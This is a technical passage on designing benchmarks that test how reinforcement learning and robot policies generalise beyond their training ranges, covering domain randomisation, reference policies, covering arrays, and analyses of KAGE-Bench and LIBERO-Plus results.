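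Memory may be useful for extrapolation, despite the poor results of RL². In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021), a carefully tuned policy with memory matched EPOpt with PPO on interpolation in Hopper and beat it on extrapolation. Design details mattered a great deal. For example, shortening the memory from 64 steps to 5 raised the extrapolation success rate from 29% to 42%. The paper also used a different underlying algorithm, so the improvement does not come from memory alone, but the 2018 scores for RL² probably reflect the implementation more than the idea.

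### Finding the parameter that caused a failure

In E, every parameter lies outside its training interval at once, so the test cannot show whether PPO's low score in Hopper comes from motor power, body density, joint friction or some combination of them.

E also leaves a large region untested. In HalfCheetah, the two extreme intervals for each parameter are together as wide as the training interval. If the three parameters vary independently over their full ranges, all three are normal in one eighth of cases and all three are extreme in another eighth. Neither R nor E includes the remaining three quarters, where one or two parameters are extreme, as in a robot with a single worn part.

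The difference can be large, as *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* found in four simulated control tasks. Its method trains a policy at the usual settings and adjusts the reward function using scores from 25 other environments, in which two physical parameters vary between 0.1 and 3 times their usual values. The researchers then tested the policies on a 15 × 15 grid that extended to 4.5 times the usual values. In most tasks, returns stayed high when only one parameter exceeded 3 times its usual value. They dropped sharply when both did, and a test built like E would have recorded only that drop.

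A designer can avoid this by making one test set for each parameter, in which only that parameter leaves its training range, and one more in which all the parameters leave their ranges together. Three parameters therefore need four extrapolation sets. If the policy passes each of the first three but fails the fourth, the failure comes from combining the changes.

### When one setting controls difficulty

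Some generators have a single difficulty setting instead of a separate range for each physical parameter. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, built such generators for four arcade games. Raising the setting from 0 to 1 adds enemies or objects to collect and makes the layout more complex. In two of the games, it also enlarges the playable area.

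They trained agents at a fixed difficulty of 0.5 or 1, or at one that rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. They tested the agents on 30 new levels at each of two difficulties. The table shows average scores after 60 million training steps in Zelda, where the player has to find a key and leave through a door. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the maximum possible score is 100%.

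| Training | Test at 0.5 | Test at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 3.45 (76%) | 4.00 (57%) |
| Fixed at 1 | 0.27 (−3%) | 3.56 (50%) |
| Rising with success | 3.44 (76%) | 4.28 (61%) |
| Maximum possible | 4.40 | 6.87 |

On the harder levels, the score of the agent trained at 0.5 falls from 76% to 57% of the maximum. Its raw score still rises, from 3.45 to 4.00, because harder levels offer more points.

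The agent trained at difficulty 1 scored no better than random play at 0.5, so training on hard levels does not always prepare an agent for easier ones. With 100 million training steps, its score at 0.5 rose to 3.05, which suggests it had just needed more training. A designer who tests only above the training range would miss this kind of failure.

The generators of Justesen and colleagues are limited in the same way as CoinRun's, because one difficulty setting changes several features together. The setting also did not cover everything that matters. In Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers, agents trained with rising difficulty won 57% of generated levels at difficulty 1 but none of the five human-designed levels.

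### Plotting the score against the size of the change

Testing on two or three versions of a task shows that performance falls, but not where the fall begins. Zhao and colleagues trained policies in the standard versions of five simulated control tasks, then tested them with physical parameters drawn from a bell curve centred on the standard values. They widened the curve step by step and plotted the average return at each width, σ. They summarised the results as the area under the plot, Σ Δσ × R(σₙ), where R(σₙ) is the average return at width σₙ and Δσ is the step between widths.

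In the walking task Walker2d, the average return of PPO fell from 3,725 with no change to 3,229 at a width of 0.2 and 2,462 at 0.4. In separate tests of single parameters, the policies were more sensitive to the robot's mass than to wind.

Training on varied parameters had mixed effects. In Walker2d, the policy trained at a width of 0.2 scored 2,985 when tested at that width, slightly below the policy trained without variation, and the training made no difference at 0.4. In HalfCheetah, varied training doubled the area under the curve, from 1,871 to 3,748.

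Testing at fixed distances from a parameter's default value shows more clearly where a policy fails than sampling from a bell curve does, because even a wide bell curve produces many ordinary environments. For any one parameter, about 38% of the sampled values lie within half a standard deviation of the default. If success rate is plotted against distance, the area under that curve doesn't show where the failures occur. A policy that succeeds half the time at every distance has the same area as one that always succeeds in the nearer half of the tested range and always fails in the rest, but users would need to treat the two very differently.

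Zhao and colleagues also compared seven variants of PPO and found that a higher training return usually went with a smaller area. For changes in physical parameters, the correlation was between −0.42 and −0.63 in four of the five tasks. With only seven variants, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 in size to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of a trade-off between training return and generalisation, but it is still a good reason not to choose a policy by its training return.

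### Automatic domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, a policy trains in many versions of a simulator with randomly chosen parameters, usually so that it will later work on a real robot. Somebody has to choose the ranges, and ranges that are too wide at the start can prevent learning. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice at OpenAI. Their method, automatic domain randomisation (ADR), works as follows:

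1. Give every parameter a range, with both ends at the value measured on the real robot.
2. Pick one parameter and one end of its range at random. Set the parameter to exactly that value and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy and store its score under that end of the range. For the robot hand, the score was the number of goals reached in an episode.
4. Once enough scores have accumulated, average them and clear the store. If the average is at or above an upper threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move it inward. Otherwise leave it where it is.
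5. Repeat, with ordinary training episodes drawn from the current ranges in between.

The team measured the total width by the entropy per parameter,

entropy = (1/d) Σ ln(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where d is the number of parameters and lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper ends of the i-th range. Raising e to this power gives the geometric mean of the widths. The measure has limits. Two ranges of width 1 have the same entropy as one of width 4 and one of width 1/4, and switching a length from metres to centimetres increases it. It is therefore useful for comparing policies on the same parameters in the same units, and a benchmark should publish the individual ranges as well.

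The researchers tested ADR on a simpler task than the cube, in which the hand turns a block to up to 50 target positions in a row. They compared it with ranges they had tuned by hand in earlier work. In simulation, they tested every policy on those hand-tuned ranges.

| Policy | Entropy | Mean width | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges | −0.348 | 0.71 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
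| ADR, small | −0.881 | 0.41 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, medium | −0.135 | 0.87 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 0.126 | 1.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, extra large | 0.305 | 1.36 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, largest | 0.393 | 1.48 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Policies trained on wider ranges did better on the robot, but the wider ADR policies had also trained for longer, and each policy had only ten trials on the robot. The fairest comparison is between the hand-tuned policy and the large ADR policy, which both trained for about 14 days. They scored almost the same in simulation, but the ADR policy did about five times as well on the robot. A test confined to the hand-tuned ranges could not have predicted this difference.

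Widening the ranges gradually also helped. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges taken from the ADR run, the policies learned more slowly on wider ranges.

### Using the same loop as a test

The hand-tuned policy had no ADR entropy of its own, so the researchers estimated one by freezing the policy and running the loop without further training until the ranges stopped changing. They treat the resulting figure, −0.348, as an upper bound.

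A benchmark can use this procedure for any policy. Suppose a walking robot's friction and load both start at 1, and the thresholds are success rates of 80% and 60%. The loop might settle at friction between 0.5 and 1.4 and load between 0.7 and 1.9. The designer then reports these as the widest ranges the frozen policy handles by that standard. The results are comparable only if the designer uses the same thresholds, step size and starting point for every policy.

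A simpler version could use the rule that Justesen and colleagues used in training, which raises the difficulty after a win and lowers it by the same amount after a loss. The difficulty then stays level on average only when wins and losses are equally common, so with a frozen policy it should hover around the level at which the policy wins half its games.

The result needs three checks. One is for failures in the corners of the ranges, where several parameters are near their limits at once. If the policy fails at the lowest friction whenever the load is in the heaviest fifth of its range, it still succeeds in 80% of episodes at that friction and passes. The designer should therefore draw fresh environments from the corners after the loop has settled.

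The range can also widen by chance when it should not. Suppose the policy's true success rate at some point is 60%. With ten episodes per decision, it still has a 17% chance of reaching the 80% needed to widen the range. With 100 episodes, this almost never happens.

The loop can also stop too early, because it ends at the first failure. A robot might stumble at one particular load that makes its legs vibrate, but still walk well with heavier loads. A few tests beyond the first failure are therefore worthwhile.

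### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

Packer and colleagues ran into the main confound in MountainCar, where A2C's scores rose from 79.8 on Default to 84.1 on Interpolation and 89.7 on Extrapolation, the opposite of the expected order. When they mapped the rewards over the two parameters, they found that much of the extreme range, E, combines a strong push with conditions in which the car climbs the hill easily, so the less familiar environments were also easier.

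In other tasks, the extremes are harder. Gravity's turning force on a pendulum is proportional to the pendulum's mass times its length. When both are 1.5 times their usual values, the force is 2.25 times as large, and even the best controller may fail if the motor's maximum force has not changed.

The remedy is again to train a second policy directly on the test contexts, but this time each test setting has its own, called the reference policy. In the following invented example, the tested policy learned to walk with loads up to 1.5 times the usual weight, and random actions never succeed.

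| Load | Tested policy | Reference policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 88% | 92% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 57% | 60% | 0.95 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | undefined |

The tested policy loses 31 points between loads of 1.5 and 2, but the reference loses 32, so almost all of that drop comes from the task getting harder. Between 2 and 2.5 the tested policy loses 37 points and the reference only 10, so the tested policy fails to generalise in this range. A load of 3 may be impossible, so a score of zero there is not evidence about generalisation.

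When random actions sometimes succeed, the designer should subtract their score first:

normalised score = (tested − random) / (reference − random).

Packer and colleagues' design already includes such a reference, EE, although none of their three summary scores uses it. Training and testing on E shows how well an agent can do there with suitable training, so comparing RE with EE would remove much of the confound.

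A reference can also be a planner that knows the true rules. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) uses one for a puzzle in which the agent changes one cell in a row of 32, after which a hidden rule updates the whole row. The goal is to turn every cell to zero within 32 steps. Under rules that were absent from training, the learning agents in the main comparison succeeded in about 4% to 6% of attempts. These raw rates exaggerate how far the agents fell short, because even a planner that knew the rule succeeded in only 18.7%. On a scale where the planner scores 100, DQN's 4.8% becomes 26.

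The planner had a limited budget, so its score is not an upper bound. Another program, which was not told the rule, tracked which rules fitted what it had seen and scored 20.2%. Pan also found that every rule was solvable in a smaller version with 16 cells, but this does not show that every rule is solvable in the full-sized puzzle.

A weak reference policy makes the tested policy look better than it is. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, policies that could see the hidden physical parameters often scored below policies that could not. The paper attributes this to tuning, because the policies that could see the parameters used settings chosen for those that could not. Each reference policy needs its own tuning and several training runs.

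Reference agents may also need gradual training. In Frogs, agents trained directly at difficulty 1 never won a generated level at that difficulty, while agents trained with rising difficulty won 57%. A designer who had used the directly trained agents as the reference would have concluded that the levels were impossible. It is safer to train the reference agents at easier settings before training them at the target setting.

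### A procedure for nested ranges

The designer can now combine these methods, starting with one parameter:

1. Choose a scale. For quantities that multiply, such as mass and friction, equal ratios make better steps than equal differences, because halving a mass is then as large a change as doubling it.
2. Set two or three nested training ranges around the usual value, for example 0.8 to 1.25, 0.67 to 1.5 and 0.5 to 2 times that value.
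3. Choose fixed test points that extend well beyond the widest range on both sides, and use the same points for every policy.
4. Train policies on each range, with the same number of steps and with enough contexts to cover the widest range.
5. Train reference policies at the test points and measure random play there.
6. Repeat for each of the other parameters, then test points where all of them are outside their ranges.

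*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a layout of this kind with one training range. Each of its environments scales either mass or friction by 1.5^λ, with λ spread evenly between −2 and 2. Training uses factors between 0.66 and 1.52, and the extrapolation test uses factors of 0.44 to 0.53 and 1.95 to 2.25. The gap on each side keeps the test tasks clearly different from the training tasks, but finding where performance starts to fall also requires test points inside the gaps.

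Comparing policies trained on nested ranges is another way to check difficulty. A load of 2 lies outside the range 0.67 to 1.5 but inside 0.5 to 2. If policies trained on the narrower range succeed 57% of the time at that load, and those trained on the wider range 59%, then the narrower range lowers success by only two points on the same task. The same comparison at a load of 1 shows how much wide training lowers success under ordinary conditions. In HalfCheetah, Packer and colleagues noticed that agents trained on R and E took shorter, stiffer strides, which made them slower but less likely to fall.

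To plot the results, the designer needs a distance from the training range. For a range from a to b on a ratio scale, the distance of a value x is

log₂(x/b) if x is above b, log₂(a/x) if x is below a, and 0 if x is inside the range.

A distance of 1 then means twice the upper limit or half the lower one. In the mass and friction environments above, the most extreme values on both sides have a distance of about 0.6. For quantities that add, such as an angle, the designer can instead divide the difference between the value and the nearest limit by the width of the range.

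Some environments vary in ways that have no such scale. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* varies the layout of a grid and uses one number, α, to control how far the training layouts differ from the test layouts. In training, obstacles and goals appear at each square with a probability proportional to e^(−α × distance from the centre), while in the test they appear mostly near the edges. As α grows, the overlap between training and test layouts vanishes. But a larger α also packs the training obstacles and goals more tightly around the centre, so the training layouts become less varied.

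For text problems, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* measured distance by similarity of meaning. It trained language models by reinforcement learning on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets at increasing distances. For both model sizes tested, the gains from training shrank with distance and became losses on the most distant set. An average over the five sets would not have shown this change from gain to loss.

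The final plot shows the normalised score against distance, with separate lines for each parameter and for values above and below the range. The raw scores of the tested, reference and random policies belong beside it, because the normalised score is unreliable where the reference policy rarely succeeds. With 400 episodes at each point, the standard error of a success rate is at most 2.5 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs.

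The designer can also report the distance at which the normalised score first falls below a limit fixed in advance, such as 0.8. In the walking robot example, a straight line between the normalised scores at loads of 2 and 2.5 crosses 0.8 at a load of about 2.1. But the score could drop suddenly anywhere between those two loads, so the designer should test a few more loads in that range before reporting the figure.

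## Increasing the number of parameters

A plot of score against distance works for one parameter or a few, but as parameters are added, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. Ten parameters at five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one second per episode, running each combination once would take 113 days, and one episode provides very little evidence about a success rate.

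### The shrinking overlap with training

When test ranges are wider than training ranges, adding parameters also makes a test context less likely to lie inside the training region. Suppose each test range contains the training range and is twice as wide, and the evaluator draws every value uniformly and independently. Each value then has an even chance of falling inside its training range, so with d parameters the chance that the whole context lies inside the training region is (1/2)^d.

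| Parameters | Contexts wholly inside the training region | Average number of values outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5 |

With ten parameters, about 89% of the test contexts have between three and seven values outside their training ranges, and only 1% have exactly one. If a policy scores lower on a benchmark's ten-parameter version than on its three-parameter version, the reason may be that it had to extrapolate in more parameters at once. Narrower test ranges would not help much, because to keep all ten values inside their training ranges in half of the contexts, each test range could be only 2^(1/10), or 1.07, times as wide as its training range. It is simpler to fix the number of parameters that take values outside their training ranges and draw the others from inside.

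### Is everything extrapolation in high dimensions?

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that models almost surely never interpolate on datasets with more than about 100 dimensions. They count a prediction as interpolation only if the new point lies in the convex hull of the training data. They conclude that the usual distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is a doubtful guide to how well a model generalises.

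*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that in high dimensions most of a region's volume lies near its boundary. With one parameter, 90% of the contexts fall in the middle 90% of the range. With ten, only 35% have every value in the middle 90%, and with fifty, only 0.5% do. A finite sample also encloses very little of the region. By Wendel's theorem, 20 random contexts with ten parameters have only an even chance of enclosing the region's centre, which is the easiest point to enclose. If there are more dimensions than training points, the hull is flat, like a line segment on a page. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull test "ultimately useless" in that case.

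The replies accept the geometry but question its importance. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, lies outside the hull of the training images. But it describes them as not too far outside, and argues that this limits how much a model's behaviour can vary there. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) looked at the activity in a network's last hidden layer instead of the raw data, and found that most test samples there did lie inside the hull of the training samples. Even so, measures of closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

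Both sides therefore give benchmark designers a reason not to rely on the hull. With ten parameters, a test context can lie outside the hull of the training sample even when every parameter is within its training range. It is more informative to record how many parameters are outside their training ranges, how far outside they are, and whether the remaining values occurred together in training.

### Ways to cover the space

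No design can test everything, so the choice of design depends on which failures the designer wants to find. The table compares seven designs for ten parameters with five values each.

| Design | Number of settings | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter at a time | 41 | The effect of each parameter near the default | Every interaction between parameters |
| Full grid | 9,765,625 | Interactions of any size among the chosen values | Failures between the chosen values |
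| Random sampling | Any | The average score and common failures | Rare combinations |
| Latin hypercube | Any, fixed in advance | The same, with even coverage of each range | Particular pairs of values |
| Sobol sequence | Any, ideally a power of two | The same, often with better coverage of pairs | Rare combinations, and some pairs in small samples |
| Covering array for pairs | A few dozen | Failures that depend on one or two values | Interactions of three or more values |
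| Adaptive search | Depends on the search | Rare and severe failures of one policy | How common failures are |

Changing one parameter at a time makes failures easy to explain. It takes one test of the default setting, plus four tests for each parameter to cover its other values. But as the earlier braking example showed, this method would miss a crash that happens only when high speed and a slippery road coincide.

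A full grid would find that crash, and it is practical if the designer tests only the lowest and highest values of each parameter, since ten parameters then have 1,024 combinations. But this grid would miss a failure that occurs only in the middle of a range, such as a robot's legs vibrating under a moderate load.

Random sampling can draw from the full range of every parameter, and it gives an unbiased estimate of the average score over the designer's chosen distribution. However, it may miss some combinations of values. In the five-value example, a hundred random draws would miss about 19 of the 1,125 possible pairs of values, and any particular combination of three values would have only a 55% chance of appearing.

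Building2Building varied its buildings using a Latin hypercube, which spreads the values of each parameter evenly but doesn't control how they combine. With four contexts and two parameters, the lowest value of one could appear with the lowest value of the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, so that no context would pair a low value with a high one. A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points designed to fill the space evenly as points are added. In its first two dimensions, the first four points each fall in a different quarter of the square. The designer can also extend the list later without discarding earlier tests. Designers usually randomise the sequence slightly to estimate the error of the average.

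### A small covering array

A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two parameters. The example below uses four parameters of the maze generator described earlier, each with three values. A full grid would need 81 tests, but nine are enough to include every pair of values.

| Test | Walls | Keys | Slip | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
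| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |

Suppose a policy copes with dense walls and with dim light but not with both. Only test 8 combines them, so only test 8 fails. The designer doesn't yet know the cause, because the test contains six pairs of values. Four more tests, each returning one parameter to its default, would show that the failure disappears when either the walls or the light returns to normal, but not when the number of keys does. (Slip is already at its default here, so three tests would do.)

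The array includes only a third of the combinations of three values, so it could miss a failure that needs dense walls, dim light and two keys. One bad value can also hide other problems. If the policy always fails at a brightness of 0.5, we can't tell from tests 3, 4 and 8 whether the other pairs they contain also cause failures.

Covering arrays come from software testing. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied reported failures in several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser. Most failures depended on only one or two parameters, and none depended on more than six. This is a good reason to start with pairs, but a learned policy may behave differently from hand-written code. Its success rate can decline gradually as many small changes add up, without any single pair causing the decline. Its results also vary between episodes,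 so each row of the array needs many episodes with different layouts.

### Searching for failures

An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next context. It works best with a measure of how close the policy came to failing, because pass-or-fail results can't guide the search until it finds its first failure.

In the braking example, the distance left between the stopped car and the obstacle is such a measure. The car stops 33 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s on a dry road, 23 metres from it at the same speed on a slippery road, and 11 metres from it at 20 m/s on a dry road. It never collides in these tests, but a search that tries to reduce the distance would keep the higher speed, lower the friction next and find the crash. The loop from automatic domain randomisation, described earlier, is a simple search of this kind that moves one limit at a time.

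The search looks for failures on purpose, so its results don't show how often the policy fails. It also targets only one policy. If a benchmark consists of contexts where policy A failed, policy B may look better only because nobody searched for its weaknesses. A search that runs thousands of noisy episodes will also find some failures caused by bad luck, so the designer should repeat each apparent failure with fresh seeds.

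### KAGE-Bench: one visual change at a time

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) tests generalisation in a two-dimensional platform game, almost always by changing one thing at a time. The agent sees only an image and has to run and jump to the right. A configuration file controls 93 parameters, including the background, the agent's appearance, the lighting and image filters such as blur. The simulator can run 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor, but training a policy on the images ran at about 52,000 steps per second.

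The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings. Each pair is meant to change one visual parameter and leave the rules of the game alone. To explain why this isolates the cause of a failure, Cherepanov and colleagues write the policy's behaviour in a game state s under visual setting ξ as

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) × O_ξ(o | s),

where the sum runs over the possible images o. Here O_ξ(o | s) is the probability that the game draws image o in state s, and π(a | o) is the probability that the policy then chooses action a. Changing ξ affects the score only through the actions the policy chooses, because the game responds to those actions exactly as before.

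This rules out harder physics as an explanation, but a test image might still contain less information than a training image. For example, heavy noise could hide an obstacle from any policy. A reference policy trained directly on the noisy images would show how much of the drop in performance was avoidable.

For each pair, the researchers trained ten PPO policies from different random seeds, for 25 million steps each. The table shows average success rates, where success means covering nearly the whole course.

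| What changes | Pairs | Success, training setting | Success, test setting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% |

Under the filters, success fell from 0.83 to 0.11, while the distance covered fell by only 11.7%. The agents kept moving but usually failed to finish, so a benchmark that measured only distance would have largely missed the drop in success.

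Results varied widely within each group, which the averages don't show. Among the distractors, adding characters drawn from 27 designs had no effect on success, while adding seven shapes identical to the agent reduced it by 92%. The background results depended heavily on the training colours. Policies trained on a black background fell by 98.9%, from 0.90 to 0.01, when the background became purple, lime or indigo. Policies trained on red, green and blue backgrounds fell by only 18.8%, from 0.80 to 0.65, on the same three test colours. Training on three colours was apparently enough for most policies to learn to ignore the background colour.

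### Reading the KAGE-Bench scores

The main objection to these scores is that each is a maximum. The researchers tested every policy repeatedly during training, kept its highest score in each setting and then averaged those maxima over the ten seeds. They wanted to know whether a method could overcome a visual change at some point in training, without the result depending on when training stopped. But nobody deploying a policy can use the test results to choose the best moment to stop. The best training score and the best test score may also come from different points in training, so the two may not describe the same policy.

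Taking the maximum also inflates scores by chance. Each check used 128 episodes, so if a policy's true success rate stayed at 50%, the standard error would be 4.4 points and the highest of 20 checks would average about 58%. This bias makes moderate test scores look better than they should, but it cannot explain a collapse to 0.11, because the finished policies probably did no better than that.

Some of the variation comes from policies that never learned the game. Several pairs have an average of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10, which is exactly what nine perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. The nine filter pairs all have the same listed training setting, without filters, yet their average training success ranges from 0.60 to 1.00. Training one set of policies and testing it under all nine filters would have removed this source of noise and needed 10 training runs instead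 of 90.

A program that ignores the image and always jumps to the right succeeds 59% of the time. The policies succeed only about as often when tested with a new agent appearance (60%) or distractors (56%), and much less often with filters. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since constant jumping earns a very poor return, and Cherepanov and colleagues recommend reading success and return together.

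The groups are also not a general ranking of visual changes, and the researchers warn that the order may differ for other agents. They chose the 34 pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of policy, to include both mild and severe failures. Covering random parts of the training images with coloured patches improved test success in seven of the eight hardest pairs. Success rose from 0.04 to 0.23 with four added lights, but reached only 0.03 with all the hues shifted.

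KAGE-Bench provides almost no evidence about interactions between parameters. One pair changes both the agent's shape and its colour. Success fell by 31.3% on this pair, compared with 30.0% for shape alone and 14.1% for colour alone. There is no sign that combining the changes caused an extra drop, but the training scores of the three sets of policies differed too much for a firm conclusion.

### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change to robot tasks

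LIBERO-Plus applies a similar method to robots. It builds on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. LIBERO-Plus tests vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. By 2025, several of these models completed more than 95% of the standard LIBERO tasks.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven features of these tasks: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, image noise and the layout of the objects. They divided these into 21 components. The camera, for example, can move up to twice as far away, circle the scene or turn by 2 to 10 degrees. They generated 14,000 variants, removed those that all or most of their models solved, and kept 10,030. The table shows success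 rates in percent for four of the original models, none of which had been trained on the changes.

| Kind of change | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard tasks) | 76.5 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera | 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot start | 3.5 | 46.2 | 6.0 | 31.9 |
| Language | 23.0 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 79.5 |
| Light | 8.1 | 69.0 | 85.0 | 88.7 |
| Background | 34.8 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 93.3 |
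| Noise | 15.2 | 21.2 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| Layout | 28.5 | 31.9 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| All changed variants | 15.6 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 69.6 |

UniVLA and π0 perform almost equally well on the standard tasks, but UniVLA handles a new starting position much better, and π0 handles image noise much better.

Removing the easy variants leaves more room for improvement, but the scores then understate how often a model succeeds under a randomly chosen change. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 37.2% of the variants with a new starting position before this filtering and 31.9% after it.

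A policy can also score well under one kind of change because it ignores the input that changed. OpenVLA-OFT seemed to handle reworded instructions well, so Fei and colleagues tested it with no instruction. On one of the four groups of tasks, its success rate hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually fetched the original object. The model had been ignoring much of the instruction. When changing a parameter has no effect, the designer should therefore check that the policy uses that input, by removing it or by changing it so that the correct behaviour changes too.

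Splitting a kind of change into components helped in the same way. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object moved, and a single layout score would have combined these two results.

### Two changes at once

Each of the 10,030 variants makes only one kind of change, but Fei and colleagues also tested combinations on OpenVLA-OFT. They left out language changes and ran 2,000 trials for each of the other six kinds alone and for each of the 15 possible pairs.

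Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change, and s₁₁ the rate with both. The paper's measure of interaction is a covariance among the successful trials, which simplifies to

Δ = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)².

It is zero when s₁₁ = s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀, meaning the second change lowers the success rate by the same proportion whether or not the first is present. A negative value means the two changes together lower the success rate more than this rule predicts. The table applies the rule to five of the pairs, using OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1% on the standard tasks as s₀₀.

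| Changes | Success with each alone (%) | Predicted for both (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 57.3 and 85.8 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Background and noise | 85.8 and 71.5 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Camera and light | 57.3 and 82.1 | 48.4 | 39.7 |
| Camera and robot start | 57.3 and 39.1 | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| Layout and light | 71.8 and 82.1 | 60.7 | 57.2 |

Changing the background reduces the number of successes by about 12% when nothing else changes, but by 34% when the camera has already been moved. Testing only one change at a time would therefore underestimate how much the background matters.

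All 15 pairs fell below the prediction, 12 of them by a statistically significant amount. With 15 comparisons, some could be significant by chance, but five remain so after a strict correction. Differences in task difficulty, the usual objection to such a rule, would push the observed rates above the prediction, because the tasks a model still completes after one change would tend to be those it completes after another. The evidence for harmful interactions is therefore fairly strong, though it covers only one model and no combinations of three or more changes.

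### Training on the changes

Fei and colleagues then used their generator to make more than 20,000 training examples and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its total score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. However, the training examples included camera positions within about 5 degrees of those in the test, so the camera test measures interpolation for this model, whereas models without such training face an unfamiliar kind of change.

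The extra examples included no new starting positions for the robot. Success there rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so the training carried over weakly to a kind of change it had left out. (The starting position thus served by accident as a reserved parameter of the sort recommended earlier.)

*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) lists this model separately from policies that never trained on LIBERO-Plus, and *X-World* (2026) leaves it out of the comparison. Both approaches are better than ranking all the models together.

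### Scores in late 2026

By late 2026, policies not trained on LIBERO-Plus had outscored the 2025 model. *E0.5* (2026), which trained on LIBERO alone, succeeded in 8,905 of the 10,030 variants, or 88.8%. The next table compares the 2025 model's results with some of the highest scores that *E0.5* and *CogACT2* (2026) report for policies whose final training used only standard LIBERO data.

| Kind of change | Trained on LIBERO-Plus data, 2025 (%) | Standard data only, reported in late 2026 (%) | Policy |
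|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 92.8 | 84.4 | E0.5 |
| Robot start | 30.3 | 83.7 | E0.5 |
| Language | 85.8 | 86.4 | ABot-M0 |
| Light | 94.9 | 98.5 | E0.5 |
| Background | 93.9 | 94.1 | π0.5 |
| Noise | 89.3 | 92.7 | Cosmos Policy |
| Layout | 77.6 | 85.1 | VLA-JEPA |

The older model does better only when the camera changes, which it had been trained on. The largest improvement is on changes to the robot's starting position, where almost every model failed in 2025.

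"Standard data only" describes the last stage of training. Some of these policies, including π0.5, had first trained on large collections of data from other robots, which may have contained varied cameras, rooms and starting positions. Cosmos Policy had no such earlier robot training and still reached 82.2% in total, against 84.4% for π0.5, so that training cannot fully explain these scores. A designer who wants to know which changes are new to a policy also needs a record of its earlier training.

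*ΔWAM* (2026) reports even higher scores for three kinds of change: 96.2% for the robot's starting position, 96.4% for noise and 91.2% for language. It says only that the model was trained on "the official demonstrations", so it is unclear whether the training data included LIBERO-Plus data. Its reported total of 87.8% also doesn't match its scores for the seven kinds of change, which average about 82.8% when weighted by the number of variants of each kind.

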